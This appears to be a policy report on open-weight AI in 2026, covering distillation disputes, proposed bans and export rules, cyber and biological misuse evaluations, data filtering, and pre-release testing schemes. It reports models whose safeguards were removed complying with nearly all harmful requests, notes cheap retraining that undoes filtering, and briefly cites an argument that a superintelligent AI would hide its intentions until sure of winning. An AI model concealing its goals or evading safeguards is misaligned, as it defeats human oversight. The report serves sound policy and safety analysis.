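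Distillation saves computing power, so a company with few chips gains the most from it. Dario Amodei argued in July on Anthropic's website that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of the American frontier but can't take them past it. That limit is plausible, since a distilled model learns mainly from things the model it is trained on can already do.

Distillation may also be getting less useful. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, attributes much of open developers' progress to constant distillation from the best closed models. But he points out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a score. This depends on a large supply of realistic tasks with reliable scoring, and a closed developer can keep those private while it sells the model's answers.

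### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused the company of developing the model by distilling Fable 5. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, and threatened sanctions.

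Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. DW reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the accusation lacked a factual basis and called it a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Neither reply rules out distillation by Moonshot, because a model with an original architecture can still learn from another model's answers, and distillation by American companies would not show that Moonshot had done none.

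Fable 5 could have improved only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had only about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers before it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train. Moonshot could still have collected many answers in that time. Anthropic says a campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, and at that rate 18 days would yield about 12 million.

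Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. In February Anthropic said it had linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges made through hundreds of fake accounts. In September it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and only it can see its records.

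Better evidence comes from people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot, who told Reuters that stronger safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot too. One said Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models instead. If they are right, Chinese developers rely on distillation enough that losing it disrupts their schedules. But nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without distillation, so how many months it takes off their lag is unknown.

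Even a modest effect would let closed developers slow their open competitors by guarding their models' answers more closely. The slowdown would be only partial as long as any one closed developer's models remained easy to copy.

### Could Washington ban Chinese open models?

Kimi K3 revived several proposals that the Trump administration had dropped the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four:

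- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with the foreign organisations on it;
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models;
- an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- rules against Chinese open models under the government's powers to protect supply chains.

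Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. That is hard to reconcile with the public statements of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the source named no company.

The government has since restricted its own use of Chinese models much more than anyone else's. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, and that contractors who find any must report them within three business days. In August a White House framework for testing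 new models stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The House committees go further in their November report, which recommends keeping all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A hospital might count as critical infrastructure, so it could be barred from using GLM-5.2 to check its software.

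The Entity List may be a weak tool against weights that anyone can download. Hugging Face, an American company, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines when Z.ai was already on the list. To avoid friction with Beijing, the administration also held off on listing DeepSeek in June 2026, though an interagency panel had approved the move (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

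Cheung and Wang claim that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Congress could pass a new law, which would probably work better against hosts and large companies, which are easy to find and likely to comply, than against individuals who already have the files. But most people who use the largest open models depend on a host, so even a ban that reached only hosts would cut off most American users.

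### China's draft export rules

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed a more direct form of control, which would require licences to export the core technology of advanced models, including their weights. The rule would cover a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

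The draft exempts weights that are already public. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, so the rules would mainly affect whether they can get the weights of future models.

Chinese officials say they don't intend to stop open releases. A spokesperson promised immediate clearance once a developer files the paperwork, but an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) thought it unclear what that would mean in practice. The licensing rules were still a draft on 17 November, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, but a requirement to register exports in advance took effect immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October.

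Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also exceeds two trillion parameters, less than three weeks after the registration rule began. So far, the new system has not kept a leading model closed. But it gives officials a list of planned releases and, if the draft becomes law, a legal way to refuse one. The Chinese government would then have to approve the open models that are supposed to free users from needing Anthropic's permission.

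### If releases stopped tomorrow

Everyone who had downloaded a model could keep using it, and hosts could keep selling access. People would also keep improving existing models by compressing them further, connecting them to better tools and training adapters for particular jobs. A school that used Kimi K3.1 Pro for tutoring might hardly notice the difference for years.

The hospital would notice much sooner. If closed models kept improving, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the public frontier by December 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can handle also kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best closed models could by then do tasks about 18 times as long as the open model could.

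### Could volunteers or governments train the next one?

Developers normally train a large model in one place because its chips have to combine their results constantly. A full set of changes to a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes more than three hours on a home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits a second, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of such exchanges. Newer methods let each participant train separately for many steps and then send only a small, compressed part of the changes.

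These methods work at a moderate scale. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI described Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who needed nobody's approval to join. They were hardly hobbyists, though, since each ran a server with eight data-centre chips. The same rule of thumb as before gives a rough comparison with publicly funded and commercial training:

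| Training run | Who supplied the computing | Approximate operations | Compared with the largest Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 32% |
| Largest Chinese models | Companies | 2 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

Volunteers may be more useful for reinforcement learning, because separate machines can attempt tasks independently and send back only the results. The startup Prime Intellect showed this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it refined on contributors' machines. But INTELLECT-2 started from a model that Alibaba had published, and a volunteer project that starts from a company's weights can't replace that company. For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect started from one of Z.ai's models and used a single cluster of 512 chips.

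Public money looks more promising. Apertus, the Swiss national model, used about a third as much computing as the largest Chinese training runs but is far less capable than Kimi K3. The difference must lie largely in data, methods and later training, which a supercomputer alone doesn't provide.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for each H100, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $28 million, which many governments could afford. The billions that Interconnects mentions must also cover researchers, failed experiments, reinforcement learning and the next model a few months later. A government could pay for all that, but it could then also decide that a particular model was too dangerous to publish.

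## Does releasing weights help attackers more than defenders?

A government that trained its own model would have to decide, as Moonshot and Z.ai do now, whether publishing the weights would do more harm than good. Attackers could already do some of that harm with other tools, so developers should count only the release's *marginal risk*, which is the harm it adds.

Suppose a ransomware gang has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital with its present tools and a 12% chance with a newly published model. The marginal risk of the release is the increase of two percentage points, not the full 12%. If the hospital uses the same model to repair its software and cuts the gang's chance to 7%, the release has made the hospital safer.

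### Compared with what?

Developers can make the marginal risk of a release look larger or smaller by choosing what to compare their model with. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares its Inkling model mainly with other open models, and concludes that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk. Moonshot chose an easier test for Kimi K3.1 Pro, aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. But attackers can't freely use everything at the frontier, because the best closed models come with filters and account bans. An open model that matched Mythos could pass Moonshot's test and still give attackers capabilities they couldn't freely use before.

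Comparing a model with other open models has a different flaw, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), though no single developer added much. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, since a developer can't choose who downloads the weights. Some of them work at Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights.

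The benefit to defenders also depends on which models they can already use. A hospital with access to Mythos gains little security from a weaker open model. Defenders gain most when closed developers turn them away or filters block their requests, as happened to Hugging Face in July. The security case for open weights therefore depends partly on how badly vetting works. If it worked perfectly, every defender would have the best closed models and no attacker would, so publishing weights could only help attackers.

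### Software and disease

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter want defenders to have models as good as the attackers'. In the version Microsoft published, they also argue that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. Writing on Anthropic's website, Amodei doubts this, mainly because of biology.

The signatories' argument works best for software. Once a developer has written a fix, every user can copy it with almost no effort. Developers can also look for flaws before releasing a program, when attackers have not yet seen it. If any one of a thousand teams finds and reports a flaw, every user can benefit.

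But users have to install the repair. A hospital may delay an update for months because it can't switch off a scanner, or because the scanner's maker has gone out of business. A published repair also shows attackers what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Open models therefore help defenders most where updates are quick and automatic.

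Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software, because a vaccine requires research, trials, factories and billions of injections. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Even with that extraordinarily fast programme, the first vaccine took most of a year to reach the public, and most of the world waited longer. If 100 infections doubled every week unchecked, there would be about 100 million after twenty weeks, and by then a thousand teams that understood the virus perfectly might still not have made anyone immune.

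A biological attack is harder to begin than a cyberattack but much harder to stop once it has begun. A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer, whereas someone who wants to start a pandemic also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, which may stop an attack before it starts. The tests that Amodei wants before release can show what information an attacker could get from a model, but not how fast a society would respond to an attack.

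### What the tests found

When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking skills of open models, the models' safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of the 70 short tasks, but this barely changed the results. The institute also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices.

| Open model | Older closed model | Cost per task (open / closed) | Cost of one long network attack (open / closed) |
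|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 / $15.17 | About $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's run of the network attack was cheap, but it also got less far. Even so, $1,000 would pay for about 3,600 of the short tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80 with Opus 4.5. Low prices probably help the gang more than the hospital, because the gang can try thousands of targets and the hospital has one network to check.

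Newer open models are more capable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Anthropic found a much smaller gap when it asked models to write working attacks on software flaws, with GLM-5.3 succeeding in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Both results could be right if open models write individual attacks almost as well as the best closed models but often fail to combine them into a long operation.

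Tech Against Terrorism measured something close to marginal risk for terrorism by comparing models' answers to harmful requests with what a competent person could find by searching the web. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open and four closed models, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a search would provide, and 15 of the 27 models gave such help at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. But the testers graded only text, so the results don't show that anyone could have used the answers to carry out an attack.

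Open models did not do consistently worse than closed ones. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. These results are reassuring only about models in their original form. Two open models in the test whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

### What attackers have actually used

Many of the best-documented attacks involved closed models. Lawfare describes a report that a hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that a seller of hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that a group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

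In early 2026 criminals seem to have preferred closed models even when they wanted to escape supervision. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found growing interest in running models privately, but users on underground forums kept finding that these models performed worse than commercial ones. One underground service, Xanthorox, was advertised as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial ones.

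Most evidence about open models comes from later in the year. According to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, cited by NDTV, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. The firm says DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers because it is powerful and cheap and has weak safeguards. But TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and the groups might have increased their attacks for other reasons. Hackers can also use DeepSeek through a hosted service, so some of this misuse might have happened even if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

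Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 watched one such attacker closely. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an AI agent, running mainly on DeepSeek, that chose targets and tried to break into them after receiving instructions by text message. In one session it found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed. AI saved the hacker a great deal of time choosing targets, but none of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three.

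These cases suggest that closed models have been at least as useful to attackers as open ones so far. But the record is probably biased, because a company that runs a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, while nobody keeps such logs for a model on a criminal's own machine. Unit 42 discovered its case only because the hacker's agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation.

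The record may also be out of date. By July, researchers had told Axios that open models were approaching the hacking skills of the best closed ones and giving attackers more options outside monitored services. TeamT5 had still not seen an attack that used Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The hardware costs that keep the hospital from using the strongest open models have therefore held back some attackers too, but those costs will fall for both the hospital and the attackers.

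### What developers can do before release

Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a sturdier approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

The paper *Deep Ignorance* describes the best-known test of this idea. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, worked with the AI Security Institute and Oxford University to train several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model got all the training data. For the others, an automatic filter removed documents with terms typical of hazardous biology, in some cases after a small AI model had checked them. The researchers then gave the models about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could contribute to a biological weapon. The best filtered models did little better than guessing, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. Even after long retraining meant to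 restore the missing knowledge, they still did worse than the unfiltered model.

But the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant information. A filtered model that can search the web or read a user's documents may therefore make up for much of what it never learned.

Retraining is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing EleutherAI's filtering would take less than $100 of computing. They also tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at viral proteins, and larger models were affected more. But about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These figures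 exclude the expertise and suitable data that an attacker would also need, which may be the greater obstacle.

Filtering training data still works much better than trying to make a finished model forget. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering was up to ten times as resistant to retraining in models of 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, regaining the knowledge took over 20 times as much retraining data as after filtering alone. If the cost rose by the same factor, an $80 repair would cost about $1,600. That might deter a lone amateur, but it would hardly deter a state or a criminal group.

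Moonshot used filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to hacking from the model's training data and from its practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The measures cut the score by only about a tenth, and the model still did better than its predecessor.

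Hacking ability may be harder to remove from a model than dangerous biological knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that much of that knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. But finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code that Moonshot's customers pay for. Removing more of a model's hacking ability would probably make it worse at programming and at helping a hospital check its own software.

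*Modular training* is meant to put each dangerous subject in a separate part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) added small modules to an ordinary network, including one for virology and one for cybersecurity. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the network. The developer can later delete a module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject.

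In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this method worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects, and it took only a fifth as much training to produce five versions. It did better than filtering when only half the training data carried subject labels, which matters because no developer can label everything correctly. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and nobody knows whether later training would mix the subjects together again. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, which is only a rough guide to how much they would help an attacker.

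Modular training would also bring back part of the priesthood concern. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and keep the full version for itself and the people it approves. Everyone else would have a strong general model but would need the developer's permission to use the full version for research on viruses.

Developers can also test the most harmful version of a model that someone else might make. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling. Training a model to comply is a much better test than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests. But attackers will have years to work on the weights, and better tools, so a test before release can only estimate what they will achieve. Inkling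 was also an easy case, because stronger open models were already available.

Careful testing helps only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, delayed its launch by two weeks for more safety tests, and eventually published the weights. In tests by the firm Irregular, the model then did better at hacking than any other openly available model the firm had examined.

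### Should governments wait for a smaller disaster?

Scott Alexander expects governments to ban open weights eventually, but he doesn't think people who worry about AI should campaign for a ban now. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he argues that the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demands drastic measures after the first harm. He therefore thinks early campaigns use up goodwill and usually fail, and are worthwhile only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

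He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Crime with open models does not meet it, he argues, since it would start small and give governments time to react.

This argument is convincing for most hacking. Criminals already break into systems every day, so better tools would probably show up as more thefts and larger losses long before the internet became unusable. A ban imposed after the damage couldn't recall the model that caused it, but an old hacking model becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. The main exception would be an attack that did enormous damage all at once, such as one that shut down power grids in several countries.

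Alexander's confidence that governments would react is harder to support. In its August testing framework, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, the White House chose not to restrict published open models. CTC Sentinel reports more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. Governments have not responded with a ban. Perhaps these harms were too small or scattered to count as a foreshock, or AI's part in them was too hard to see.

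A ban might also fail to stop the people it was meant for. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines that nobody monitors. In a survey that Gomes cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Employees who break a workplace rule are very different from terrorists, but the survey suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce.

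Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists have been very ineffective, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Someone might then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

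Alexander raises the strongest objection himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after one model doubles an attacker's effectiveness and before another multiplies it by a thousand. If that interval is one year and attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 61% (e^−0.5). With five attempts a year, it is below 1%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking would alarm governments anyway. If he is right, the warning would probably come in time, but both replies are guesses about how terrorists and politicians will behave.

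Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attacker who is twice as effective may kill twice as many people. An outbreak of a contagious disease, by contrast, keeps growing if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and otherwise dies out. A small improvement in an attacker's skill could therefore turn a failure that nobody noticed into a pandemic, with no smaller disaster in between. Banning the model afterwards would leave it in circulation and just as dangerous, because people's bodies don't become less vulnerable each year the way software can.

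One can therefore reasonably accept Alexander's argument on hacking but reject it on pandemics. Governments could let developers publish models that are good at hacking until the damage became serious, but require tests for biological risk before anyone published a strong model's weights. Alexander could accept such a rule, since he is willing to support otherwise good policies that happen to hurt open weights, as long as their supporters admit the harm.

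## Can strong AI be shared without releasing the weights or trusting a few firms?

If a developer withholds a model's weights because of test results, somebody still has to decide who may use the model. Leaving that decision to the developer brings back the priesthood concern. Several proposals try to avoid both releasing the weights and leaving the developer in charge of access. They can be judged partly by whether they keep the model from people who would do harm with it and whether they limit the discretion of whoever controls access.

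| Arrangement | Does it limit dangerous use? | Does it limit the gatekeeper's discretion? | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, reasons and an appeal | As far as the vetting works | Yes, if the appeal is independent | Companies published some conditions but no independent appeal |
| Fixed head start for defenders | Only where defenders can finish repairs in time | Over the length of the wait, not over who goes first | Voluntary 30-day review in the US |
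| Mandatory tests for open and closed models | Yes, where a government can enforce them | Moves the release decision to the tester | Developers test their own models in the EU; bills pending in the US |
| Deeper access for researchers | Yes, especially if nobody gets a copy of the weights | Only if outsiders choose the researchers | By the developers' invitation |
| Public models and computing power | Depends on the public body's rules | Adds another gatekeeper to turn to | A few national projects |
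| Guaranteed shares of computing power | No | Over how much people can use, not what for | A suggestion |

### Published criteria and a right of appeal

The most modest change would leave the developer running the model but limit its freedom to choose customers. The developer would have to publish its criteria for access, answer each application by a deadline, give reasons when it refused, and let applicants appeal to people who don't work for it.

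The appeal matters because most refusals would probably be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and ten of them are fronts for criminals. If the developer catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses only 1% of the others, it turns away about 100 honest applicants (9,990 × 0.01), so about 92% of its refusals are wrong.

The main objection is that criminals can read the criteria too, and can learn from the reason for a refusal what to fake next time. An appeal panel can partly solve this by considering evidence that the applicant doesn't see. British immigration tribunals already do this in national security cases, where a lawyer with security clearance represents the person who can't see the evidence.

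American policy has moved towards more secrecy. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and makes participation voluntary. But the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models the order covers, and officials help developers choose which partners get early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer can do little to challenge the government's decision that its model is covered. A company that officials left off the partner list would presumably find it even harder to challenge its exclusion. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this role against companies it is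 in conflict with.

### A head start with an end date

A fixed head start limits how long a developer can restrict access to a model. Defenders might get a new model first, but after thirty days the developer would have to release it to everyone unless an outside body agreed to an extension.

The people on the early list would still have an advantage. If a developer released a new flagship model every ninety days, people on the list would have a better model than everyone else for a third of the year. But a company could no longer leave the end date open, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November.

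Thirty days suits some defenders much better than others. A hospital that needs ninety days to update a scanner would be exposed for the last sixty, and thirty days would do almost nothing against a new virus. The waiting period could instead last until most affected machines had the fix, but then the end date would not be fixed in advance, and the developer could argue for continuing to withhold the model.

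The June order contains only part of this idea, because its 30-day limit applies to the government's turn but not to the partners'. Z.ai did something similar with open weights when it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the model.

### Testing open and closed models alike

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for the strongest models. He compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers pay for. FINRA writes and enforces rules for them under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision.

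The new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above their thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, and weaker models would be exempt.

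Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money. To keep the companies from running the body, he wants independent experts to hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

This would take the release decision away from developers, but the new body would have discretion of its own. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A developer whose model failed would need a similar right of appeal, which Hassabis does not mention.

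He wants the body to update its thresholds as AI improves, which could also leave a gap. If the thresholds rise with the frontier, an open model that stays four months behind might never reach them. Its developer could then publish it untested, even if it had the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. It would be safer to tie the thresholds to what a model can do and raise them only when defences improve.

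Compulsory tests may suit large companies, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argues about OpenAI, which called in June for mandatory testing by a US agency. Such reviews favour well-funded firms and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a protective "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

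Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers much of this. A startup that adapts GLM-5.2 would face no test, and a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it examined. A 30-day wait for everyone would not put open models further behind. But the tests would still be harder for open models to pass, since their developers can't rely on filters.

Other critics want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for this and for compulsory independent audits. A company-funded body might satisfy them if the SEC had to approve its rules, but probably not if supervision were a formality.

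Foreign developers are a harder problem. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why they would submit to American approval, and reports that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries. Hassabis's answer is that they would otherwise lose access to the American market. That would matter much less to a company that publishes weights on a Chinese website, where people all over the world can download them, than to one that sells a hosted service.

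China's draft export rules could create another obstacle. Testing an open model properly requires its weights, because testers need to see what the model can do after retraining. If the draft becomes law, Moonshot might need a licence from Beijing to send unpublished weights to an American tester. Each country could test its own companies' models and accept the other's results, but that would require an agreement they don't have.

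### How much testing was compulsory by December 2026?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favoured outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator under the SEC. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

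The administration instead chose an accord that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page document at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let independent directors review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

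Congress had not passed a testing law either. The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the largest models publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). That standard is vague, but the June order to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it and that the other had not agreed to the changes.

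The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that the largest Chinese training runs exceed. Developers of such models must evaluate them and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. But the developers do the evaluations themselves and don't need a regulator's approval before release.

### When should a developer stop publishing weights?

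A test is useful only if someone has decided which results should stop a release. Three papers on open weights differ widely on which results those should be, and none sets a numerical limit on capability.

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, recommend several tiers of openness. Developers would publish most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

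They want common thresholds because companies have been using different ones. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that danger, so DeepSeek's decision may have been reasonable, but outsiders had no shared standard to judge it by.

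Özcan and colleagues accept that AI may improve until some models are too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Critics of a priesthood fear this result, but Özcan and colleagues regard it as responsible governance. Yet a developer can go on using a model that it doesn't release.

Their plan also relies on independent institutes, and the American one shows how fragile that independence can be. In June the White House told CAISI, the US testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared that summer. But by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House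 office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, who would place each model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people have modified the model, so the developer publishes the weights.
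- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer offers staged, hosted or vetted access.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line in a field such as hacking or biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Whether a model's weights are safe to publish depends on both what the model can do and how well society can cope with it. If DNA companies screened every order, for example, a developer could safely publish a model that would be too dangerous to publish today. But countries differ in how well they can cope, and weights published in Norway are also available in Malawi.

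Another weakness of leaving the choice to developers is that once one publishes a dangerous model, the others' caution makes little difference. Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its own is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

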